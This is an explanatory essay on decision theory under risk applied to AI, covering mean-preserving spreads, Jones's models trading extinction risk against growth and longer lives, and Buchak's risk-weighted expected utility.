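# Whether a wider range of possible outcomes from AI is itself a reason for caution

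## What it means for outcomes to widen while the average stays the same

Forecasters often think that advanced artificial intelligence might cure diseases and multiply incomes, but might also kill or disempower everyone. Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, treats this as a general feature of science, because understanding the world better gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. Some people conclude that a wider range of outcomes is by itself a reason to go slowly with AI, even if the good and bad possibilities balance. Others reply that the width of the range makes no difference then. The dispute draws on the theory of decision under risk, which economists developed largely for choices about investment and insurance.

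AI researchers see a wide range of possible outcomes. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 and asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. The economists Wynne and Derr describe a similar range in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They plot a path to near-limitless plenty and a path to extinction alongside the ordinary growth of American incomes, but they see little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either extreme.

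The survey answers are opinions about an unprecedented event. They describe only a future with such machines, with no comparison to a future without them, so they cannot establish that AI widens the range of outcomes or that it leaves the average unchanged.

### The claim

The claim compares two probability distributions over how the future goes, one for faster AI development and one for more cautious development. The average outcome is the same in both, but with faster development, very good and very bad outcomes are more likely and middling ones are less likely. According to the claim, this wider spread alone makes faster development worse.

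The condition that the average stays the same matters because someone who expects AI to turn out badly on average already has a reason for caution, without any theory of risk. The claim that a wider range of outcomes is itself a reason for caution is of interest to someone who believes that the prospective gains and losses cancel out. Whether they do is a separate and difficult question.

### Expected value, variance and fat tails

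The average here is the expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the cautious course leads to an outcome worth 100 for certain, while the faster course has an even chance of leading to 40 or 160. The expected value of the faster course is half of 40 plus half of 160, which is also 100, so the two courses differ only in spread.

The most common measure of spread is variance, the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean. Both outcomes of the gamble are 60 away from the mean of 100, so its variance is 60 squared, or 3,600. The certain outcome has a variance of zero.

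A fat tail is an end of a distribution where extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. Under a bell curve, outcomes far from the middle are so rare that they barely affect the average. By contrast, a 1% chance of an outcome worth 10,000 adds 100 to the expected value, as much as the certain outcome above. If the possible outcomes of AI have fat tails, then anyone who estimates their average is mostly estimating the likelihood and size of events that nobody has observed.

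### Three descriptions of the same change

Variance is easy to calculate, but it does not capture what people usually mean by greater risk. Rothschild and Stiglitz gave the standard account in *Increasing Risk* (1970). They considered several intuitive ideas of what makes one gamble riskier than another and proved that three seemingly different ones are equivalent.

The simplest way to define a riskier gamble is as the original gamble with noise added. For example, a guaranteed 100 becomes riskier if 60 is added or subtracted on a coin toss. The noise must average zero for every possible original outcome, not just overall. Rothschild and Stiglitz also describe a lottery in which some prizes are replaced with further lottery tickets, each with an average payoff equal to the prize it replaces. This version suits AI because the future without AI is already a lottery, and the claim is that AI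 turns some of its prizes into new lotteries with the same average.

Another way to widen a distribution is to move some probability from the middle to both ends, in amounts that leave the mean unchanged. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread. In the example, all the probability starts at 100, then half moves down to 40 and half moves up to 160. In more complicated cases, getting from one distribution to the other can take a sequence of such moves. *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) gives a straightforward method for constructing the sequence for simple money lotteries.

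The remaining idea defines risk in terms of preferences. Under expected-utility theory, a chooser assigns a utility to each outcome and picks the option with the highest average utility. A risk-averse chooser has a concave utility function, meaning one that never gets steeper as outcomes improve. One gamble is riskier than another with the same mean if no risk-averse chooser prefers it to the other.

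This equivalence lets us compare the two courses without knowing anyone's exact preferences. If the faster course is a mean-preserving spread of the cautious one, no risk-averse expected-utility maximiser will prefer it, however mild or severe the aversion. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that the converse also holds, so a utility function is concave if and only if no mean-preserving spread has a higher expected utility than the original distribution. Within expected-utility theory, then, disliking spread is the same thing as placing less value on each extra unit. Any further reason to dislike spread has to come from outside that theory.

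Rothschild and Stiglitz proved their result only for outcomes between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling, a restriction that bears on AI. They left the unbounded case open. With no ceiling and a fat enough tail, the variance or even the mean can be infinite. If the mean is infinite, it is unclear what it would mean for the average to stay the same.

### Why a curved utility function penalises spread

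The mathematical reason is Jensen's inequality. For any concave function u and any gamble X,

average of u(X) ≤ u(average of X).

A concave utility curve never rises above a straight line drawn tangent to it at the mean outcome. Along that line, gains and losses around the mean cancel exactly, so the line's average height equals the utility of the mean. Since the curve is never above the line, average utility cannot exceed the utility of the mean. Rothschild and Stiglitz use the same inequality in one step of their proof. At each original outcome, adding noise that averages zero lowers average utility or leaves it unchanged, so it cannot raise average utility overall.

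The size of the penalty depends on how sharply the curve bends. Economists usually describe the bend with γ (gamma), the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and the utility function

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

With γ = 0, the function is a straight line. With γ = 1, the formula is undefined, so economists use the logarithm of x, which belongs to the same family and adds the same amount of utility each time x doubles. With γ = 2, the function becomes −1/x, and the value of extra units falls even faster.

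In the example, with logarithmic utility, a fall from 100 to 40 lowers utility by 0.92, while a rise from 100 to 160 raises it by only 0.47. The loss of 60 therefore changes utility about twice as much as the gain of 60. With γ = 2, it changes utility four times as much.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure outcome, in the original units, that a chooser ranks equal to it. With linear utility, the certainty equivalent of the 40/160 gamble is 100, so the chooser is indifferent between the two courses. With logarithmic utility, it is the square root of 40 × 160, which is 80. With γ = 2, the average of 1/40 and 1/160 is 1/64, so the certainty equivalent is 64. That chooser would give up as much as 36 units of the average to eliminate the spread.

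The penalty for risk depends on how wide the gamble is, as well as on the curvature of the chooser's utility function. To someone with logarithmic utility, an even chance of 90 or 110 is worth the same as a certain 99.5 or so. That is half a unit below the average, compared with 20 units for the wider gamble. A small widening is therefore a weak reason for caution, even for people who are clearly risk-averse.

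Whether to pursue AI can depend on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that its results are extremely sensitive to humanity's risk aversion. In its model, a benevolent planner with a coefficient above 1 would probably avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it were almost completely safe. The model does not hold the average outcome fixed, so this result reflects changes in the average as well as the spread.

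### Why variance alone is a poor guide

A second gamble has a 26.5% chance of 0 and a 73.5% chance of 136. Its mean of 100 and variance of 3,600 are almost exactly those of the 40/160 gamble. But the second gamble can lose everything, while the first always leaves at least 40% of the original amount, and their certainty equivalents differ.

| γ | Even chance of 40 or 160 | 26.5% chance of 0, 73.5% chance of 136 |
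|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 73.5 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 0 |

The zeros arise because these utility functions fall without limit as the outcome approaches total loss. They would still be zeros even if the chance of total loss were one in a million, which is a good reason not to apply the formula mechanically to extinction.

Some risk-averse choosers prefer the second gamble. For example, a person might value each unit up to 136 equally and units beyond 136 not at all. This utility function is also concave. To such a person, the first gamble is worth 88, the average of 40 and 136, while the second is worth 100.

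Neither gamble is a mean-preserving spread of the other. Rothschild and Stiglitz's condition compares how far, on average, each gamble falls short of a given level. Of two gambles with equal means, one is a spread of the other only if its average shortfall is at least as large at every level. At a level of 40, the 40/160 gamble has no shortfall and the 0/136 gamble has an average shortfall of 10.6. At 136, the average shortfalls are 48 and 36, so the order reverses. When the order reverses, some risk-averse people will prefer one gamble and some the other.

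A mean-preserving spread always raises the variance, but not every increase in variance is a mean-preserving spread. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that ranking by variance agrees with expected utility in every case only when utility is quadratic. A risk-averse quadratic curve eventually turns downward, so that more of a good thing becomes worse. Higher variance in AI outcomes is therefore not enough to support a conclusion without knowing where in the range the extra probability has gone, and especially whether any of it has gone to the worst outcomes.

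### What the average is an average of

So far the numbers have had no units. The choice of units can change whether the average stays the same at all.

Economic forecasts usually measure the range of outcomes in money. A working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) sets out scenarios to 2030 that range from less than half a percentage point of additional GDP growth to growth of 15% a year. But money is a poor scale for the worst outcomes. Measured in income per person, the loss from extinction is at most 100%, while the possible gains have no obvious limit. A 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an 11% rise in income therefore average out to almost no change, though hardly anyone would consider that an even trade. At the historical American growth rate of about 1.9% a year, which Wynne and Derr report, income rises by 11% in under six years.

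The average outcome depends on whether one counts years of life or lives. Counted in years, a person could lose all their remaining years or might gain many more from better medicine. Counted in lives, a 1% chance that all eight billion people die has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 80 million. Including people who would have been born later changes the total.

The average that stays the same can also be a date. *AI Safety* (2024), a paper on how safety work can backfire, argues that mitigation efforts may spread out the dates at which AI systems fail, and that this is a losing strategy even if the average date does not change. Suppose, for illustration, that the damage from a failure starts at one unit in year 0 and doubles with each year of progress. A failure in year 10 then does 1,024 units of damage. An even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 has the same average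 date, but its average damage is about 16,400 units, roughly sixteen times as much.

The remaining option is to measure outcomes by their overall value, with the diminishing worth of money or life already included. For someone whose utility is the logarithm of their income, an even chance of 40 or 250 units of income is as good as 100 for certain, although the gamble's average income is 145. If "the average stays the same" refers to overall value, the gamble's higher average income already makes up for diminishing returns. Subtracting a further penalty for them would count them twice.

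### What caution means

Caution here means choosing the slower, smaller or more easily reversed course in developing and deploying AI. It can range from a few more months of testing before a release to an international halt. At the demanding end, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends slow and careful development until existential risk is negligible, and suggests a level below 0.001% per century.

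A serious case for caution has to include its drawbacks. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), households can veto AI development, but they permanently lose a fraction of their consumption because a veto requires heavy government intervention. Households that are risk-averse enough use the veto even when AI would raise total consumption. Their choice reflects worry about who receives the gains as well as about the range of outcomes.

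AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop, even though many of them think the worst outcomes are possible. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports on a later round of the AI researcher survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024. In that round, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

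### The competing positions

One argument for caution is that each further gain in consumption or life is worth less than the one before, so an equal gain does not make up for a loss. The economist Charles Jones has built a model of AI and growth on this idea of diminishing returns. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule, risk-weighted expected utility, that lets a chooser give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would, whatever the shape of the utility function. A third argument is that a chance of ruin, a loss from which no recovery is possible, is worse than its place in an average suggests. Others argue that the bad outcomes of AI are further below the present than the good ones are above it, so a range that looks balanced actually extends further on the bad side. Opponents of all these arguments hold that once outcomes are measured by their overall value,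 only the average matters.

Settling that dispute would still leave two practical questions open. The first is whether AI does leave the average outcome unchanged. The second is whether caution is less risky, since a world that develops AI more slowly remains exposed to disease, war and whatever less cautious developers build in the meantime.

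## The argument from diminishing returns

Economists who doubt that AI's benefits can outweigh its dangers usually start from the diminishing returns to consumption. Someone who is already comfortable gains little by becoming far richer but loses a great deal by dying, so a gamble between enormous wealth and extinction can be a bad one even when the odds look good in monetary terms. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) used two simple models based on this argument to examine how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking in exchange for much faster growth.

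### When to switch the AI off

In the simpler model, a planner acting for everyone decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year the AI has a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. The planner picks the T with the highest expected utility, counting death as zero.

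One more year of use raises consumption by g, but it also brings a probability δ of losing everything that life is worth. To compare the two, Jones expresses the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u′(c) is the slope of the utility curve, or how much a little extra consumption is worth. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, about six times the average American's consumption of $40,000. So v is about 6 today. The planner should keep going as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, and stop when

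v(c) = g/δ.

The size of the population and the planner's discount rate multiply both sides equally, so they cancel.

Suppose the AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and the annual risk of extinction is 1%. The planner then runs it until v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, rises from today's 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on γ. With logarithmic utility, v rises by 1 each time consumption multiplies by about 2.7, so consumption must rise 55-fold. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher, so the planner stops after 4.5 years, at a 4% risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a 2% risk.

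If the annual risk is 2%, then g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever γ is. The break-even risk is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. A planner with logarithmic utility would go from 40 years of use to none as the risk rose from 1% to 1.7%. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and nobody can estimate the real one to within a fraction of a percentage point, so the model is useful for showing what the answer depends on but not for deciding how long to use the AI.

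Jones's model also makes AI look better than it should by assuming that growth stops for good once the AI is turned off. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), a post that extends the model, lets the economy grow at 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. In one case with nearly logarithmic utility, the best period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15, but most of the other cases change much less.

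### Why the gamble has to be so favourable

In this calculation, diminishing returns make gains above today's level of consumption less valuable, but they also make death a greater loss, because death takes away the consumption below that level. If utility were proportional to consumption, a year of life would be worth exactly the consumption it contained. It is worth about six times as much because the first units of consumption, which buy food and shelter, matter far more than the last.

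A simpler gamble shows both effects. Suppose that without AI, consumption would stay at today's level forever, and that AI brings a single chance of extinction followed, if humanity survives, by a permanent rise in consumption. Jones's utility functions give the following values for the rise that would just make up for the risk.

| Chance of extinction | Rise that keeps average consumption the same | Rise needed, γ = 1 | Rise needed, γ = 2 | Rise needed, γ = 3 |
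|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| 5% | 5% | 37% | 46% | 65% |
| 10% | 11% | 95% | 200% | no rise is enough |
| 15% | 18% | 188% | no rise is enough | no rise is enough |

A gamble that kept average consumption the same would be bad in every row, even with logarithmic utility. In the first row, γ hardly matters because the result depends almost entirely on the value of life. A year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1% risk of extinction is as bad as losing about 6% of consumption. The curvature of utility above today's level of consumption becomes the main factor only when the gamble is large.

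### The ceiling on abundance

In the entries where no rise is enough, utility is bounded, meaning it has a ceiling that no amount of the good can lift it past. Jones's utility function has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never reach 7. Even unlimited wealth would therefore make life at most one-sixth better than the average American's is now. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the improvement is at most one-twelfth.

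Jones's second model uses this ceiling to study a singularity, by which he means an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite. The planner now adopts the AI permanently or not at all, and adopting it carries a single probability of killing everyone. The model also follows the economy through time. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The risk cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which adopting the AI is still the better choice. For a singularity that does not change mortality, it is

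1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v₀) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r),

where v₀ is today's value of a year of life (6), g₀ is ordinary growth (2%), and r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future after allowing for births and deaths (also 2%). With γ = 2, the first factor is 1/7 and the second is 1/2. The cutoff is therefore 1/14, or about 7%.

Adding up the utilities gives the same answer. At a discount rate of 2%, a constant stream of 7 is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, utility starts 1 unit below the ceiling, but growth shrinks the gap by 2% a year and discounting reduces its weight by another 2%. The total shortfall is 1/0.04, or 25, so the future without AI is worth 325. The singularity therefore adds 25, which equals the expected loss from a 1/14 chance of losing 350. The cutoff is 7%, rather than the 14% that the first factor alone would give, because ordinary growth would have brought people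 much of the benefit anyway, only later.

Making AI even more productive adds little to the acceptable risk. With γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% for an AI that raises growth to 10%, and only about two percentage points higher for an AI that makes consumption infinite.

These gambles are not mean-preserving spreads, because any chance of infinite consumption makes expected consumption infinite. Yet a planner with γ = 2 turns them down if the risk of extinction is 8%. This result is stronger than the claim that a wider range of outcomes is bad when the average stays the same, because here diminishing returns outweigh an infinite rise in the average. But it also needs the stronger premise that utility has an upper bound, whereas any concave utility function disfavours a mean-preserving spread.

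The model no longer supports caution when γ is 1 or less. Utility then has no ceiling, so infinite consumption is worth infinitely much, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as one more reason for economists' usual focus on values above 1. Many people will share that reaction, but it is a reaction to the model's conclusion, and someone who uses the model to argue for caution cannot also choose γ on the grounds that lower values lead to recklessness.

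*The Economics of p(doom)* also finds the split at γ = 1 when the risk rises towards an upper limit as AI makes people richer, instead of arriving all at once. The planner tolerates much of this risk only when γ is 1 or below, which is also the only case where faster growth makes much difference.

### Longer lives as the exception

An AI that could make an economy grow by 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore recalculates his cutoffs assuming that AI cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

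| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For γ = 2 and 3, the longer lives matter far more than the wealth. If AI halved mortality and added nothing to growth, the same formula with γ = 2 would still give a cutoff of about 26%. Jones's explanation is that longer life is measured in the same units as death. Each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the last, but an extra year of life counts as much as any other year, apart from discounting. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes this reasoning further and compares AI to a risky operation that could give a patient many more years.

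These figures come from the November 2023 working paper. Jones later published the study, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in *American Economic Review: Insights*. His summaries have since given lower cutoffs for gains in consumption alone. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a fellow, he says that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. His July 2025 slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, put the cutoff at 2% or less for γ = 2 or 3, rising to 25% with halved mortality even when γ = 3. The pattern is the same throughout, but the difference between 2% and 5% shows how much the cutoff depends on the details of the model.

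In one of Jones's examples, a fixed number of people are born each year, the planner does not discount the future, and AI would double everyone's lifespan. The planner would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange. At exactly 50%, the choice is a mean-preserving spread, because AI replaces a guaranteed lifespan of 100 years with an even chance of 0 or 200. The planner is indifferent between the two, even though the range is much wider with AI. The argument from diminishing returns therefore gives a reason to avoid a wider range of consumption, but not a wider range of lifespans, unless extra years of life also have diminishing returns.

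The exception also depends on how the planner values additional people. In the model that produced the table, births continue at the same rate when mortality falls, so the population permanently grows faster, and the planner counts every additional person in full. In the blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) points out that a high enough rate of population growth would then justify almost any risk. In one example, where population growth rises from 1% to 2% a year, applying diminishing returns to population as well lowers the cutoff from 52% to 8%. The exact result is sensitive to how the calculation scales the starting population.

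Individual death and extinction may also be less alike than the model assumes. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that people can partly or fully hedge against their own mortality by having children, but not against extinction. A cure for ageing might therefore be worth less than an equal reduction in the chance of extinction to someone who cares about their descendants. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse than the same expected number of separate deaths.

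### Caring more about the future

A planner who discounts the future less is more cautious about risking extinction for wealth and less cautious about risking it for longer life. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, with γ = 2 and no change in mortality, the cutoff for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. It falls because the planner places more value on the future that extinction would destroy, and most people in that future would have been rich without AI. The cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate does.

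If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. Fewer deaths reduce the effective discount rate by another half a percentage point, from 0.55% to 0.05%. This makes the future about eleven times as valuable, so the planner will accept roughly a ten-in-eleven chance of losing it. The effect is so large because the initial rate was barely more than the reduction. A slightly different initial rate would change the result enormously, so the 91% is best read as a warning about multiplying small differences over an endless future. The example with fixed births avoids this problem, and its 50% cutoff is still a very large risk.

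### How much anyone knows about γ

Economists estimate γ from decisions such as how much insurance people buy and how they divide their savings between safe and risky assets. In a post, harsimony puts people's measured γ at around 1.5, without giving a source, and notes that investors consider strategies based on logarithmic utility too volatile for real trading, which suggests a value above 1. For a singularity, the formula above gives a cutoff of 32% if γ is 1.25, 17% if it is 1.5, and about 7% if it is 2. Knowing only that γ is somewhere between 1 and 2 would therefore leave the acceptable risk anywhere from about 7% to 100%.

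Even a precise estimate of γ would describe only the incomes at which people have been observed making choices. Suppose utility follows the curve for γ = 2 up to ten times today's average American consumption and is logarithmic after that. Almost everyone alive would behave as if γ were 2 throughout. But this curve has no upper bound, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. The result for a literal singularity therefore depends on a part of the curve for which nobody has evidence.

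The result for large but finite gains depends less on the choice of curve. At 55 times today's consumption, utility is 6.98 on the curve with a ceiling and 7.07 on the one without. On both curves, most of the available benefit comes long before that point. A critic has to argue that returns diminish more slowly just above the incomes of today's rich countries, or that AI would provide things that more money cannot buy now. Jones includes one such thing, longer life, and it changes his answer completely. Better relationships or new kinds of experience might change it too.

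A constant γ of 2 has absurd implications at low levels of consumption. The utility function 7 − 1/c is negative for anyone who consumes less than one-seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Jones notes that average living standards in the United States are around 50 times those in the least developed countries. At one-fiftieth of American consumption, utility would be −43, which would make those lives far worse than death. With γ = 3, utility is negative below about $11,100. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is about $100, which is much less objectionable, but logarithmic utility leads to enormous gambles. γ probably varies with consumption, and it may be higher among the rich than among the poor. In that case, utility could still have a ceiling, but estimates from ordinary incomes would be a poor guide to its height.

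People with different levels of consumption should also disagree about AI. With logarithmic utility and a 2% annual risk, the average American would never switch the AI on, but anyone consuming less than about 37% of the American average would. In the SIEPR article, Jones says poorer countries may be more willing to take the risk for this reason. He adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more tolerant of risk than the public. A model that averages everyone into a single planner leaves out both disagreements.

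### The value of life and the zero point

Counting death as zero is harmless by itself, because a utility function has no natural zero. The cutoff depends on how much more utility the model assigns to life today than to death, and that gap comes from the $10 million valuation. If the true figure were half as high, v₀ would be 3 and the cutoff for a singularity with γ = 2 would rise from 7% to 12.5%. If it were twice as high, the cutoff would fall to under 4%. These changes are large, but smaller than the effect of moving γ from 2 to 1.25.

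The worst outcome the model allows is zero, so it leaves out futures worse than extinction. Including them would make the gamble less attractive at any γ. The model also leaves out the many outcomes between extinction and plenty, including those in which AI makes some people rich and others poor.

### Pausing and paying for safety

Jones's first two models treat the risk from AI as fixed. If people can reduce that risk, the planner has options besides using the AI or doing without it.

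Houlden considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from a very productive AI from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. At best, the pause increases the value of the future by 3.27%. But it helps only when utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. With more sharply diminishing returns, it does slight harm. People whose returns diminish this sharply should worry most about the gamble, but they would run the AI for only a few years anyway, so a small cut in the annual risk helps them little. The pause also delays the growth that they value most.

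In the paper behind the July 2025 slides, Jones asks how much to spend on safety if AI is coming regardless. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money would remove.

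In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. If safety spending were only a fifth as effective, or the initial risk were 0.1%, the best amount would be zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third.

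Jones says in an interview with Gilson (2026) that the right amount is far more than current spending, and 1% of American GDP would be over $310 billion a year. The simulations are not independent evidence for that figure, because they draw the effectiveness of spending evenly from almost the whole range, from useless to nearly perfect. Jones's slides list the evidence on effectiveness among the open questions.

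This case for caution compares the cost of safety with the average number of lives saved, multiplied by the value of each life, so it does not rely on diminishing returns. The model's utility function has a curvature coefficient of 2, but the curvature lowers recommended spending, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. With a linear utility function and the same value of life, recommended spending under the baseline formula would be about 21% of GDP instead of 15.8%.

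## The argument from giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Jones's planner is indifferent between a certain 100 years of life for everyone and an even chance of 0 or 200 years. Many people would refuse that gamble. They might value the second hundred years as much as the first and still think a 50% chance of losing everyone is too high.

Expected-utility theory cannot represent an attitude that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility can. She set out the rule in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), building on work by the economist John Quiggin.

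### How the rule works

For a gamble with two outcomes, the rule is

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The risk function r turns probabilities into weights. It rises from 0 when p is 0 to 1 when p is 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², an even chance of the better outcome counts as only a quarter. The gamble between 40 and 160 is then worth 40 plus a quarter of 120, or 70, although its average is 100 and every unit has the same utility.

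With more outcomes, the chooser starts with the value of the worst one and adds each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a gamble has a 25% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 100 and a 25% chance of 200. The chance of getting at least 100 is 75%, and 0.75² is 0.5625, so the step from 0 to 100 adds 56.25. The chance of getting 200 is 25%, and 0.25² is 0.0625, so the step from 100 to 200 adds 6.25. The total is 62.5. In effect, the worst outcome has a weight of about 44% instead of 25%, and the best has a weight of about 6%.

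An outcome's weight therefore depends on its rank as well as its probability. An outcome of 100 gets extra weight if it is the worst possible outcome and less weight if it is the best. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, calls this attitude risk avoidance to distinguish it from ordinary risk aversion. A chooser is risk-avoidant if r is convex, meaning it gets steeper as p rises. Such a chooser can dislike mean-preserving spreads of a good even if each unit is worth the same as the last.

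The rule also penalizes small gambles more than logarithmic utility does. With r(p) = p², an even chance of 90 or 110 is worth 95, a loss of five units, while a chooser with logarithmic utility loses only half a unit. The penalty is proportional to the width of the gamble, so even a slight widening of the range is a real reason for caution, but only when the alternative is certain. Adding a coin toss to gain or lose 10 to an existing even chance of 0 or 1,000 lowers the value by 2.5 instead of 5. The future without AI is already very uncertain, so a small extra risk from AI would matter less than the first example suggests.

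Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes can change the decision when the risk is large. A planner who used r(p) = p² would value an even chance of 0 or 200 years only as much as a certain 50 years, and would accept AI in Jones's example only if the risk of extinction were below 29%, instead of 50%.

### Why the rule might be rational

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 to 49, yet it seems quite reasonable for her to choose the first. Under Buchak's rule, even a very slight curve in the risk function is enough to explain her choice.

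Buchak's defence of such choices starts by distinguishing a person's goals from how they pursue them. A person's utilities and probabilities do not determine whether to focus on making the worst case tolerable or the best case excellent. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) describes a risk attitude, on her view, as a person's own judgement about how to pursue their goals under uncertainty. Someone who will face a gamble only once gets one of its outcomes, not the average, so it is not obvious that the average is the only sensible guide.

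Pettigrew extends the point to morality. Consequentialism, the view that actions matter only for the good they produce, ranks outcomes by their goodness, but this ranking alone does not determine how to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible therefore needs a further argument to conclude that they should maximise expected happiness.

### The sure-thing principle

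Expected-utility theorists object that risk-weighted expected utility violates both the sure-thing principle and the independence axiom. The sure-thing principle requires a chooser to ignore any circumstance in which two options have the same result. Under the independence axiom, a closely related rule for lotteries, mixing the same third lottery into two others, with the same probability, should not change which is better. Harsanyi's theorem in favour of averaging depends on this axiom.

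The French economist Maurice Allais published the standard illustration in 1953. A lottery draws one of 100 tickets. The last column gives the risk-weighted values for a chooser with r(p) = p² whose utility is the square root of the prize in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing | 0.992 |
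| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing | 0.022 |
| D | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million | 0.012 |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D, and the risk-weighted values rank the options the same way. But tickets 1 to 89 give the same prize under A as under B, and the same prize under C as under D. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The sure-thing principle therefore requires anyone who prefers B to A to prefer D to C, and no assignment of utilities to the prizes will make the usual pair of preferences maximise expected utility.

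Buchak replies that the principle begs the question against people who care about a gamble as a whole. She accepts that the prize on one ticket does not change how good the prize on another is, but the prizes on tickets 1 to 89 do affect the gamble as a whole. In B they complete a guarantee of $1 million, whereas in D the chooser will probably get nothing anyway. A guaranteed minimum depends on all the tickets together, so someone who values it cannot evaluate the tickets one at a time.

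Defenders of expected utility can try to explain these preferences without giving up the principle. One proposal, which Mogensen traces to Howard Raiffa, is that people also care about regret. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $1 million would feel worse than getting nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. These then count as different outcomes with different utilities, so expected utility can account for the choices. Regret may well explain how many people answer Allais's question. But it is a poor explanation of why anyone would refuse an even chance of extinction or doubled lifespans, since extinction leaves nobody to feel regret.

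Buchak's rule is also difficult to apply in practice. Mogensen points out that it can value the same act differently if the chooser treats several possible outcomes as one. Grouping outcomes this way does not affect expected utility, because averaging within groups first gives the same overall average. Buchak's rule works properly only if each outcome on the list settles everything the chooser cares about. Forecasts about AI usually offer broad categories such as "good", "bad" and "extinction", and a risk-weighted value calculated from those could change substantially if somebody divided them more finely.

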